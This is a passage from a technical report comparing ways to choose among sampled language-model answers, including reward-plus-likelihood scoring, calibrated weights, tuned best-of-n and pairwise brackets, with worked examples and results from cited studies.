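| Wasserstein: r + w × average similarity | 49.0% to 62.2% | 10 of 15 |
| Length: r − w / number of tokens | 49.9% to 54.8% | 12 of 15 |
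| Stochastic KL | 1.4% to 42.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Stochastic Wasserstein | 49.5% to 51.2% | 5 of 15 |

The KL rule did not beat plain best-of-n at any tested weight, but its lowest win rates exaggerate the harm. Tuning chose w = 0.0001, the smallest value available, in all 15 settings. Setting w to zero gives plain best-of-n, which has a win rate of 50% by definition, so a search that included smaller values would probably have recovered most of the loss.

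Even a weight of 0.0001 can let log-probability outweigh the reward. When log-probability has a standard deviation of about 1,000, as in the Broadway example, this weight shifts scores by about 0.1. In the plots of Jinnai and colleagues, the average SHP scores of the selected answers stay between about 0.94 and 0.99, so a shift of 0.1 can exceed the differences between them. OASST scores vary by more than a full point. This difference in range would explain why, on AlpacaFarm, the KL rule won 26% of comparisons with the SHP models and 48% with OASST.

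The Wasserstein rule did best on harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, where its win rate against plain best-of-n was 62.2%. SHP-Large's rank correlation with the gold reward was only 0.09 on these prompts, and picking an answer at random had a win rate of 52.7%. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which does not use the reward, reached 57.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from relying less on a nearly useless reward. With RM-Mistral-7B, whose rank correlation with the gold reward was between 0.60 and 0.75, the Wasserstein rule's win rate was 49.9% on all three datasets.

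The results for the stochastic KL rule are hard to reconcile with its formula. The rule should draw candidates with probability proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/w). When w is very small, it should almost always draw the candidate with the highest r + w log p, which is the one the ordinary KL rule picks. Yet with OASST on AlpacaFarm, the stochastic rule won 12.6% of comparisons and the ordinary rule won 47.7%. In ten of the 15 settings, the stochastic rule did worse than a random choice among the candidates. In 11 settings, the tuned weight was w = 20, the largest value available, at which the reward should have very little influence. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the rewards contained larger errors than the theory allows for, or that the base model's probabilities had too little to do with quality. Neither explanation accounts for why tuning did not find the small weights, so the cause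 may lie in the implementation.

Their measurements also show why log-probability was a poor guide. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness. Its correlation with answer length was between −0.85 and −0.92, so on these prompts adding log p mostly favored short answers, which were not generally better.

The length rule instead favors longer answers. With w = 20, an answer of 100 tokens gains 0.2 points over one of 50 tokens, but an answer of 250 gains only 0.02 over one of 200, so the rule mainly stops very short answers from winning. It tended to do well when longer answers had higher gold rewards among the candidates that the reward model ranked near the top. For example, in the top five by OASST, the correlation between length and gold reward was 0.24 to 0.28, compared with about 0.1 across all candidates.

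All these win rates come from Eurus-RM-7B, which is itself a reward model. If it overrates long answers, the win rates are biased in favor of the length rule over the KL rule. The gap between the two rules could be smaller if humans judged the answers.

### Why a probable answer need not be a good one

Training teaches a base model to predict text, so a high probability means that a text is typical of what the model has learned to produce. Typical text can include common mistakes, such as the answer 8 in the circle problem, as well as common knowledge.

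Probability also divides among different ways of wording the same content. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to helpful answers, spread evenly over a million wordings, and 1% to a stock refusal that always uses the same words. Each helpful answer then has a probability of 0.0000008 and the refusal has 0.01, which is 12,500 times as high. Random sampling would still produce a helpful answer 80 times as often as the refusal, but choosing the highest likelihood favors the refusal because it compares individual texts. Scoring by average similarity avoids this problem because helpful answers resemble one another even when their wording differs, which raises their scores.

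Reasoning tasks can be more favourable to likelihood. PiCSAR (2025), a method for choosing among solutions to reasoning problems, uses no reward model and reports gains in accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. It scores a solution by

log p(reasoning | problem) + log p(final answer | problem, reasoning)

The second term is informative because a final answer such as 56 is short and has few alternative wordings. The model gives 56 a high probability if the reasoning leads clearly to it, but spreads the probability over several numbers if the reasoning is muddled. Averaging over the whole solution largely hides this difference, because the answer is only a few of several hundred tokens. This may partly explain why perplexity over whole responses was so uninformative in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

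### Learning the weights from examples

Log-probability is informative on some tasks and misleading on others, so its weight should depend on the task. Translation researchers had a similar problem in the early 2000s. Their systems reranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, including log-probabilities from several models, and they tuned the weights on held-out sentences to maximize a translation metric.

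Wang and colleagues do the same for best-of-n with 200 calibration problems whose answers they know. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes candidate answers to each problem, and the program records which are correct.
2. Every model in the pool scores every candidate.
3. Starting from weights of 1, the program computes the probability that soft selection returns a correct answer, averaged over the 200 problems.
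4. It adjusts the weights in small steps to raise that probability, 500 times in all.

If the combined score always ranks a correct answer first, the weights can grow without limit in step 4, because larger weights bring soft selection closer to hard selection. For their mathematics experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty for large weights.

Their first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, can read images and answered each question with a single letter. In place of a learned reward model, they used an artificial reward whose error rate they could set. They tested the calibrated weights on the other 4,041 questions.

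Without a reward, sampling from the base model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most probable letter gave 66.1%. Likelihood helps here, and the usual objections to it don't apply because each answer is a single letter with only one wording. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the base model or the reward alone. The weight on the base model fell almost to zero when the reward was highly accurate and rose when the reward was only moderately accurate.

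When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, which is roughly the level of random guessing on these questions, its calibrated weight became negative. Suppose the reward marks one of k options as correct, is right with probability a, and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. By Bayes' rule, its weight should then be

log(a(k − 1) / (1 − a))

With two options, a reward that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 20% of the time gets −1.39. The second reward is equally informative, because a developer can choose the option it rejects. The weight is zero at a = 1/k, where the reward does no better than chance. If developers allow only positive weights, they can do no better than ignore a reward that is worse than chance.

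Expecting the same from a real reward model would be risky. A reward that scores wrong answers higher throughout a dataset becomes useful once its sign is reversed. But reward hacking usually involves a reward that is right on most answers and gives very high scores to a few wrong ones, so reversing its sign would make it wrong on most answers.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and all four scored each solution by its average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 solutions. The "best simple score" is the most successful of several rules that each use either one model's likelihood or the plain sum of all four.

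| Model that writes the solutions | One solution | Best simple score | Calibrated weights, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Simple scores achieved most of the improvement over a single solution without calibration, but a developer would have to know which one to use. Calibration added another 1.4 to 3.4 points for solutions by the three weaker models and nothing for those by Phi-3.5-mini. The weights suggest that the gains came from the likelihood under a stronger model. For solutions by Gemma-3-1B, the likelihood under Phi-3.5-mini received a weight of 33.9, while the likelihood under Gemma itself received −0.04.

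Neither experiment tests a learned preference model on free text. The ScienceQA experiment uses a synthetic reward and one-letter answers, while the GSM8K experiment uses long solutions but no reward model. The results show that calibration can find useful weights for likelihoods and for a synthetic reward, but not that likelihood protects against the errors reward models make on open-ended requests.

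### Correlated errors

Wang and colleagues also derive the best weights for the idealised case mentioned earlier, with one right and one wrong answer. Let L₁ and L₂ be the right answer's lead over the wrong one under each of two signals. A lead is negative when the signal scores the wrong answer higher. Across problems, the leads follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each lead varies and how much they vary together.

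With a weight vector ω, the combined lead ω₁L₁ + ω₂L₂ has mean ωᵀμ and variance ωᵀΣω. The right answer wins when the combined lead is positive, which has a probability of

Φ(ωᵀμ / √(ωᵀΣω))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The weights that maximise this are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, the inverse covariance times the mean. When the signals are independent, each weight is simply the signal's average lead divided by its variance, so a signal counts for more if it favours the right answer strongly and consistently.

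The accuracies given earlier come from two signals that each have an average lead of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Either one alone is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%. By symmetry, the best combination weights them equally, and their sum has a mean of 2 whatever their correlation. If they are independent, the variance of the sum is 2 and the accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92%. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance rises to 3 and the accuracy falls to Φ(2/√3) = 88%, because the signals are more often wrong together and one corrects the other less often.

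More signals with the same shared errors bring limited help. For m such signals with correlation η between every pair, the accuracy is

Φ(√(m / (1 + η(m − 1))))

At η = 0.5, even an unlimited number of signals reaches only Φ(√2), or 92%, which two independent signals already achieve.

Now suppose log-probability is a much weaker signal than the reward, with an average lead of 0.2 compared with the reward's 1, and both still have a standard deviation of 1.

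| Correlation | Reward alone | Equal weights | Best weights | Best weight on log p relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 80% | 85% | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 76% | 86% | −0.33 |

Equal weights do worse than the reward alone in both cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on log-probability is negative, even though log-probability favours the right answer on average. Log-probability is then mainly useful as a measure of the error it shares with the reward, and subtracting it cancels part of that error. In this example, the best weight is positive only if the right answer's average lead in log-probability is greater than the correlation. A developer who gives log-probability a positive weight as a precaution may therefore be using the wrong sign.

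The formula requires estimates of μ and Σ, and inverting Σ magnifies errors in it when two signals are nearly redundant. Wang and colleagues tried the formula on GSM8K, estimating μ and Σ from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the calibration problems. For solutions by Qwen2-1.5B, it gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the directly calibrated weights. For Gemma-3-1B, the covariance matrix was nearly singular, and the formula gave 43.4%, slightly below the accuracy of a single solution.

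The normal distribution also leaves out the typical cause of reward hacking, which is a few answers with hugely inflated rewards. These answers hardly affect the average lead over all pairs, but they are the ones selected from a large pool. Weights that work well on average pairs may therefore fail at n = 64, so developers should calibrate the weights at the pool size they plan to use.

### Remedies without a likelihood term

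If reward hacking starts when selection becomes too strong, a developer can also weaken selection without changing the score. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, tunes n in plain best-of-n, or β in soft best-of-n with n held fixed, to maximize expected gold reward. It uses answers that have both a reward-model score and a gold reward.

A simple version of the earlier example shows what there is to find. Let u again be the share of answers that score below a given one, and suppose that the gold reward equals u for most answers, but that the top 2% owe their scores to a quirk and have a gold reward of zero. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

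(n / (n + 1)) × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹

The average gold reward of the selected answer is 0.48 at n = 1, peaks at 0.74 at n = 7, and falls to 0.67 at n = 16 and 0.26 at n = 64. The reward model can track only u, whose average for the selected answer climbs from 0.50 to 0.98 over the same range. A developer who looks only at the reward model's scores therefore sees steady progress and misses the peak, which gold rewards for a few hundred answers would reveal.

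The expected gold reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, which contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues. They claim that, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, the expected gold reward either changes in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's scores are good, the top 1% are also good, and all others are bad. The chance of returning a good answer is 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 30% at n = 30 and 95% at n = 300. A search for the best n that stopped at the first peak would reach only 63%. A single peak does follow if the gold reward rises with the reward model's score up to some point and falls beyond it, as in the previous example.

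They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. This gives finer control than plain best-of-n because μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the output is also very close to a tilted distribution. When the two have the same average reward, their divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

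HedgeTune keeps the base model at its normal strength, which corresponds to α = 1 in the tempered distribution, and never gives the reward a negative weight. Wang and colleagues tested essentially this version in the ScienceQA experiment. Once the reward's accuracy fell to 40% or below, the method set β to zero and scored 63.4%, the same as the base model. This avoided the damage from a bad reward, but the method couldn't gain the further 2.7 points that come from choosing the base model's most probable letter, because that requires a larger α.

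Another approach, pessimism, lowers a candidate's score according to how uncertain its reward is. The weighted sum is one form of pessimism that uses improbability to measure uncertainty, but disagreement between several reward models is a more direct measure. If two reward models give C scores of 3.5 and 1.0, and give B scores of 2.0 and 1.9, then ranking by the lower score selects B. This catches a quirk that only one of the models has, but not one that both learned from similar data. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) likewise state in their paper's title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

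Ichihara and colleagues note that pessimism lowers performance when the reward model agrees closely with the gold reward, because planning for the worst case makes the selection too cautious.

Plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is a strong alternative by one common measure, the win rate against a single answer from the base model. Sriraman and Block (2026) find that tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure. Ichihara and colleagues cite an earlier result by Gui and colleagues (2024) that best-of-n optimally balances win rate and KL divergence.

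If the reward ranks answers correctly, adding a likelihood term to the score can barely raise the win rate of best-of-eight selection. The best of eight answers beats a fresh answer from the base model 8/9 of the time, or 88.9%, at a divergence of 1.20 nats. The highest win rate that any distribution can reach at that divergence is about 89.0%, achieved by tilting the base model according to each answer's rank. A likelihood term can help only if the reward ranks some answers wrongly and their log-probabilities help to show which ones.

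## How can base model likelihood enter a pairwise comparison?

So far, the program has scored each candidate separately and returned the one with the highest score. A program that compares candidates in pairs can also use the base model's likelihood, either as an explicit term in each comparison or by drawing the opponents from the base model. But switching from scores to pairwise comparisons does not by itself change which candidate wins.

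### When matches and scores agree

If every candidate has a weighted sum S = w log p + r, no two sums are equal, and i beats j exactly when S_i is higher than S_j, then the candidate with the highest sum beats every other candidate and is the Condorcet winner. In a round robin it scores n − 1 points, and every other candidate scores at most n − 2 because it lost to the top scorer. In a bracket the top scorer wins from any starting position because it never loses a match. Taking the maximum therefore returns the same candidate as a round robin or a bracket, and it takes the least computation because it needs no matches.

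If a judge's verdicts on a pool contain no cycles, they rank the candidates in a single order, whether or not the judge compares weighted sums. Numbering the candidates in that order gives a score that reproduces every verdict. Such a judge may well choose better than a particular reward model, but a better reward model could have made the same choice. Pairwise selection can produce verdicts that no score could reproduce only if the judge uses information about the pair that neither answer's own score contains, or if it makes inconsistent errors.

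Guan and Du found that their individual judge prompts gave preferences without cycles in 89% to 98% of candidate triples. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would avoid cycles in 75% of triples, since six of the eight possible patterns of three results contain no cycle. A single score for each candidate would therefore reproduce most of these judges' decisions.

Some preferences cannot be expressed as scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of three equal groups, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. A randomly chosen person prefers y₂ to y₁, y₁ to y₃ and y₃ to y₂, each with a probability of two thirds, so the preferences form a cycle. There is also some evidence that having the model read both answers together helps in practice. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun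 and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Munos and colleagues in which a model that predicted the preference directly was more accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model.

### Adding likelihood to the judge's log-odds

If the judge gives a probability P_ij that i is better than j, the closest relative of the weighted sum is

log(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) + w(log p_i − log p_j)

and i wins when the total is positive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are the difference in reward, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes, so the total is S_i − S_j and the equivalence above applies. With any other judge, the formula keeps whatever the judge learned from reading the two answers together.

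In the four-candidate example, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers C to B with a probability of 82%, a log-odds lead of 1.5. B's log-probability under the base model is 8 higher than C's, so at w = 0.2 B gains 1.6 and wins narrowly. If the judge instead compares the two side by side and detects a mistake in B, its preference for C might rise to 95%, a log-odds lead of 2.9, and C would win at the same weight.

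The program needs a probability from the judge, not just a verdict. It can estimate one by querying the judge several times and counting the votes, but a 5–0 result gives infinite log-odds, which no likelihood term can outweigh. Adding half a vote to each side changes the count to 5.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.4. An overconfident judge also produces log-odds that are too large, so the right w depends on the judge as well as on the task.

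*RSPO* (2025) argues for tying a model to its base model during training, because a preference model may be reliable only on answers like those the base model writes. This argument is weaker for best-of-n selection, where the base model has written every candidate. Many rounds of training can move a model far from its base model, but picking one of eight samples, by any rule, can move the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

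Training research also suggests adding likelihood on the probability scale instead. Munos and colleagues treat alignment as a game between two models, each of which tries to produce the answer that the preference model favours. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a model to which no rival is preferred on average. In the regularised game, each player also pays τ times its KL divergence from the base model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this charge guarantees a single equilibrium. A player that always returns y pays −τ log p(y), so for two fixed answers the game reduces to a match that i wins when

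P_ij − 1/2 + τ(log p_i − log p_j)

is positive. The judge can contribute at most 1/2 here. Any log-probability gap above 1/(2τ) therefore decides the match, however certain the judge is. At τ = 0.05 that limit is 10 nats, and A leads C by 12 in the four-candidate example, so A beats C even if the judge is sure that C is better. Log-odds have no such ceiling, which makes them the safer scale when long answers differ by hundreds of nats.

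### Votes, ties and seeding

When a judge gives only verdicts, likelihood can't be added to its log-odds, but it can still count as a vote. Guan and Du decide each match by the votes of five judge prompts and let a user add another voter with a weight of 0 to 3. They tested one that favours concise solutions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, raising its weight from 0 to 3 shortened the selected solutions by 13% to 16%, and the number of problems solved fell by at most three at any weight. Log-probability could be added in the same way, as a vote for the candidate that is more probable under the base model. Since total log-probability favours short answers, the effect might be similar.

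When likelihood is added as a vote, its effect changes in steps as its weight increases. If all five prompts express a preference, the margin is 1, 3 or 5. A likelihood vote with a weight of 1 can turn a 3–2 result into a tie, and a weight of 2 can reverse it. A 4–1 result holds until the weight reaches 3, which can tie it. Like a rank, the vote ignores the size of the gap in likelihood.

With only two voters, reward and likelihood, the weights allow little adjustment. If one voter has more weight, it decides every match. If they have equal weight, a candidate wins only when it is better on both signals, and every disagreement is a tie. In the four-candidate example, the two signals rank the candidates in opposite orders, so all six possible matches are ties. Guan and Du settle ties at random, so a bracket would return each candidate with a probability of 25%, including D, which the weighted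 sum never selects. If the two rankings are unrelated, they still disagree on about half of all pairs, or 14 of the 28 among eight candidates.

The program could instead let the judge decide and use likelihood only when the judge has no preference. *From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that recommends conditions for chemical reactions and uses a second signal to break ties. A panel of AI agents narrows 5,000 candidates to 50 by comparing them in pairs. A majority vote decides each match, and if the vote is tied, the program adds up the agents' confidence. When candidates come from one base model, log-probability would be a natural way to break ties in place of a coin toss.

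Breaking ties by likelihood can make the results inconsistent. Suppose the judge can only detect quality differences of at least 1, and A, B and C have qualities of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8. The judge prefers A to C and has no preference in the other two comparisons. If the base model assigns C the highest likelihood and A the lowest, the tie-break picks C over B and B over A. The three results form a cycle, even though the judge and the base model are each consistent on their own.

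Likelihood could also set the bracket's starting positions, as in a seeded tournament. The most probable candidate would first meet the least probable, and the two most probable could meet only in the final. Seeding changes nothing if the judge's verdicts are consistent, by the equivalence above. It can matter only when the judge errs or its verdicts form a cycle, and then it helps probable candidates by keeping them apart in the early rounds. Guan and Du tried five random seedings per problem and found little change in the overall score, so this is probably the weakest way to use likelihood.

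### The base model as opponent

Likelihood also enters a round robin without an explicit term, because the opponents are sampled from the base model. The share of matches a candidate wins estimates the probability that it would beat another sample from the base model. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses this estimate in training, with five sampled answers per prompt and a model that scores pairs. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate of best-of-n over the base model in the same terms, and notes that the definition does not require the Bradley-Terry model.

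The estimate is rough in a small pool. For an answer that beats half of the base model's output, the standard error is about 19 percentage points with seven opponents and about 6 with 63. But candidates in a pool face nearly the same opponents, so part of this error cancels when the program compares their totals.

When the judge's verdicts are uncertain, the ranking can depend on how often the base model writes each kind of answer. Suppose the base model writes three kinds, X, Y and Z. The judge prefers Y to X 90% of the time, Z to X 60% of the time and Z to Y 55% of the time.

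| Kind of answer | Win rate if the base model writes 70% X, 20% Y, 10% Z | Win rate if it writes 10% X, 80% Y, 10% Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 41% | 17% |
| Y | 78% | 54% |
| Z | 58% | 55% |

Z usually beats both X and Y, but Y has the higher win rate when X is common because Y beats X more often than Z does. If the program asked the judge often enough to settle each pair by majority, Z would win every match and the frequencies of the answers would not matter. They also would not matter under the Bradley-Terry model, where an answer with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent.

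Base model likelihood can also slightly influence a reward model. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model's scores depend on which answers were in its training comparisons, and those answers often come from the base model or a related model. A model that reads both answers together is essentially free of this dependence if it has enough data.

### What happens in each round of a bracket

An exact formula describes the base model's influence in a bracket. Chen and colleagues prove a version for answers that are classed only as right or wrong. The general version below is this report's own derivation.

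Suppose that n is a power of 2, the candidates are independent samples, and chance decides their starting positions. The judge prefers y to y′ with a fixed probability, and two identical answers have equal chances. Let q(y) be the probability that a candidate entering a given round is y. The two opponents in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so they are independent draws from q. The answer y can win from either side of the match, and each way has a probability of q(y) times the chance that y beats a draw from q. The winner's distribution is therefore

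q_next(y) = 2 q(y) P(y beats a draw from q)

The first round starts from the base model's own distribution, p. After k rounds, with n = 2ᵏ, the log-probability that the bracket returns y is

log p(y) + log 2P(y beats q₀) + log 2P(y beats q₁) + … + log 2P(y beats q_{k−1})

where q₀ = p and each later q is the distribution of the previous round's winners. An answer that wins half its matches in a round gains nothing, and one that always wins gains log 2. The total gain is at most k log 2 = log n, so a bracket can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. No other selection rule can exceed that factor, because a rule can return y only if y is among the n samples. There is no such limit on the loss, and an answer that always loses disappears in one round.

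With a perfectly consistent judge, the formula should reproduce ordinary best-of-n. Let u again be the share of the base model's output that ranks below y, and ignore duplicates. Then y beats a draw from the base model with probability u, a winner of one round with probability u², and a winner of two rounds with probability u⁴. With eight candidates, the factors are 2u, 2u² and 2u⁴, and their product is 8u⁷. This matches the density n uⁿ⁻¹ from the earlier analysis of best-of-n.

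For right and wrong answers, let a be the share of right ones entering a round and c the probability that the judge favours the right answer in a mixed match. The formula becomes

a_next = a + (2c − 1)(a − a²)

which is the recursion of Chen and colleagues. They state it as a lower bound because their c is the judge's worst accuracy over all mixed pairs. In the circle problem, if 10% of the base model's solutions are right and the judge is correct 80% of the time, the share rises to 15%, 23% and 34% over three rounds. Three more rounds, with 64 candidates, bring it to 76%.

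The base model's log-probability has a weight of exactly 1 in the formula, even though the judge is never given it. The bracket therefore targets α = 1 in the notation of the tempered distribution, as plain selection by reward does, so adding w log p to each match counts the base model's likelihood a second time.

The implicit route has an advantage over the explicit one when the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the judge treats all solutions ending in 56 alike, the formula applies to them as a group, and p becomes their combined probability. Splitting that probability over many wordings lowers an explicit log p term but doesn't affect the implicit route.

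The same kind of update appears in training. Wu and colleagues repeatedly adjust a model π so that

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) exp(η P(y beats a draw from π))

where η sets the size of the step. (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses the same rule with a preference score in place of the probability.) After several rounds, the log-probability of y is again its starting value plus one term per round, apart from a constant. The main difference is severity. One round of training changes the odds between an answer that always wins and one that always loses by a factor of e^η, while one round of a bracket eliminates the loser altogether. Training can therefore recover from a bad early verdict, and a bracket has to hope for another copy of the answer elsewhere in the draw.

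### Answer frequency and pairwise judgement together

Where solutions end in a short final answer, a program can count how often each answer occurs and combine the counts with matches. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, do this for mathematics and code:

1. The program groups the solutions by final answer.
2. A judge gives each solution a score on its own, and the program adds up the scores within each group.
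3. The judge also compares solutions from different groups and gives the probability that one is better than the other. For each pair of groups, the program averages these probabilities.
4. Each answer receives μ times its total from step 2 plus its averages from step 3, less a penalty if its own solutions fare very differently against the same opponent. The answer with the highest result wins.

If every solution scores 1 in step 2 and the program skips the comparisons, the method is ordinary majority voting. Frequency affects the result only through step 2, because the averaging in step 3 gives a group of fifty solutions no more weight than a group of one. The parameter μ therefore controls how strong this effect is.

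Suppose five solutions to the circle problem end in 8 and three end in 56, the right answer. Each has a score of 1, and the judge prefers a right solution to a wrong one with a probability of 80%. Leaving out the penalty and the comparisons within a group, 8 receives 5μ + 0.2 and 56 receives 3μ + 0.8, so 56 wins if μ is below 0.3. With ten times as many solutions in the same proportions, the vote totals grow tenfold but the pairwise averages don't change, so the limit falls to 0.03. A μ tuned on small pools can therefore let the vote totals outweigh the judge's preferences in large ones, unless wrong solutions get low scores in step 2. Yao and colleagues use a judge's scores in that step instead of plain counts, and found that μ values between 0.5 and 1 generally worked best across their judges.

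They mention log-probability as another possible score for step 2 but do not use it in their experiments. It would need to be converted first, because log-probabilities are negative and each additional solution would lower its group's total, putting popular answers at a disadvantage. Ranks avoid this problem, and Kang and colleagues weight votes by rank in their self-certainty method. Log-probabilities from different models are also hard to compare, which matters because many of the test pools mix solutions from dozens of models.

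The program can also use frequency to save calls to the judge, by comparing only the few most common answers. An answer outside that set can still win on its step 2 total. This shortcut is somewhat risky when the generators are weak. In one collection, the 15 weakest models' solutions to 30 competition problems included the right answer for 27 problems, but it was among the four most common answers for only 23.

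### The Consensus Game

An earlier method combines likelihood with judgement inside a single language model. A model can both write answers and judge whether a given answer is correct, but its judgements often conflict with the answers it writes. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reconciles the two by treating them as players in a game, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator assesses answers one at a time, so the method does not compare candidates in pairs.

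The generator is shown the word "correct" or "incorrect", picked at random, and chooses a candidate answer to signal that word. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the word. Both players score a point if the guess is right. They could therefore score by agreeing to use "Nairobi" as the correct birthplace of Barack Obama and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. To discourage this, each player loses points equal to λ times its KL divergence from its starting behaviour, which comes from the language model.

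The program updates both players thousands of times. In the long run, the generator's probability of choosing y as the correct answer is proportional to

π₁(y) exp(Q(y)/λ)

where π₁ is its starting probability and Q(y) is half the discriminator's average probability that y is correct. This is a tilted distribution with Q as the reward and β = 1/λ. What the game adds is that Q itself moves, because the discriminator adjusts to the generator at the same time. With λ = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the tilt can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148.

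The program computes the starting probability π₁ by comparing the model's probability of y under two prompts, one requesting a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, rather than by using the raw likelihood. A common phrase scores well under both prompts, so it gains little from the comparison.

That contrast seems to account for most of the improvement on some tests. On the harder science questions of the ARC benchmark, picking LLaMA-13B's most probable answer gave 51.9% accuracy. Multiplying that probability by the discriminator's, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms with equal weights, gave 52.1%. The contrast between prompts gave 59.3% before the game began, and the full game gave 61.4%. On grade-school mathematics, the game scored about the same as majority voting.

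Trusting the generator too much can lower the score, as it did on a set of 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. With LLaMA-13B, the discriminator alone scored 69.2% and the generator alone 60.2%, but the game with its default settings scored only 61.1%. The score rose to 70.6% when Jacob and colleagues let the generator change more freely and kept the discriminator closer to its starting judgements.

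## Does a Condorcet winner survive a single-elimination bracket?

A Condorcet winner survives a single-elimination bracket if the judge's verdict on each pair is fixed. It beats every other candidate head-to-head, so it wins every match it plays and takes the bracket under any seeding. If n is not a power of 2, some candidates skip a round, but skipping a round can't eliminate the Condorcet winner.

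A verdict is fixed if the same two candidates always produce the same result. Guan and Du toss a coin when their judge doesn't pick a winner, so a second run could reverse the result of such a match. But a single bracket never repeats a pair, so its results are always consistent with some set of fixed verdicts. The assumption of fixed verdicts matters when comparing two seedings, or a bracket with a round robin. A program can enforce it by storing and reusing each verdict. Whether random judging errors knock out the best candidate is a separate question.

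### What the guarantee costs

Hulett (2019), in *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner*, shows that no procedure can guarantee returning a Condorcet winner in fewer than n − 1 matches. A candidate that hasn't lost might beat everyone, so a procedure can rule it out only after it loses. The n − 1 candidates that the procedure doesn't return must therefore each lose at least once, and each match produces only one loser.

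A bracket uses exactly this minimum number of matches. Other schedules can use more and still lack the guarantee. For example, if eight candidates each play three random opponents, they play 12 matches in total, but two candidates can finish undefeated because they never met.

Winning the bracket doesn't prove that a candidate is a Condorcet winner, since it has met only a few of the others. Hulett cites earlier work which found that, in the worst case, it takes 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 matches to find a Condorcet winner or establish that there is none. (The brackets around log₂ n mean rounding down.) For n = 8 that is 11 matches, and a program can reach the figure in two steps:

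1. It runs the bracket, which takes 7 matches. The winner has now beaten three opponents.
2. It plays the winner against the four candidates it has not met.

If the bracket winner wins all four extra matches, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses one, there is no Condorcet winner, because every other candidate has already lost in the bracket. The program can then stop. For n = 8, the bracket and extra matches total at most 11, compared with 28 for a full round robin. For n = 64, they total at most 120, compared with 2,016. With Guan and Du's five judge prompts, each asked in both orders, the four extra matches add 40 calls to the bracket's 70, and all 40 can run at once.

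### When no candidate beats all the others

In the earlier example with four competitors, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A bracket of four pairs D with one of the others in the first round, and whoever draws D wins the bracket. If A draws D, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. If B draws D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C draws D, A beats B and then loses to C.

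Anyone who controls the seeding can therefore choose the winner from such a cycle. If the bracket is seeded by base model likelihood and D is the least probable of the four, the most probable of A, B and C draws D and wins.

D can never win because the bracket winner always belongs to the top cycle. Members of the top cycle beat every candidate outside it, so a member can lose only to another member, and the last one remaining cannot be eliminated.

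*Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which the top cycle contains the candidates that can reach every other candidate through a chain of wins. A bracket's winner has such a chain to every other candidate, because each candidate it didn't beat lost to one it had beaten, either directly or through a chain. But the bracket's results don't show how large the top cycle is. If A beat B and B beat C, but A and C never played, the top cycle is A alone if A would beat C and all three if C would beat A.

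The top cycle can include the whole pool, in which case membership doesn't distinguish the bracket winner from any other candidate. The number of other candidates the winner beats is more informative. It must beat at least log₂ n of them, one in each round, and Hulett proves that those may be the only ones it beats. Suppose eight candidates are numbered in bracket order and their matches go as follows.

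- First round: 1 beats 2, 3 beats 4, 5 beats 6, and 7 beats 8.
- Second round: 1 beats 3, and 5 beats 7.
- Final: 1 beats 5.

Suppose candidate 1 would lose to all four candidates it didn't meet, and candidate 8 would beat everyone except 7. The bracket returns candidate 1, which beats three others, although candidate 8 beats six. Candidate 8 also beats candidate 1 and the three candidates that candidate 1 beats (2, 3 and 5). In Alqithami's terms, 8 covers 1, so candidate 1 is outside the uncovered set, the set of candidates that no other candidate covers. A round robin can't return a covered candidate, because the candidate that covers it always has more wins.

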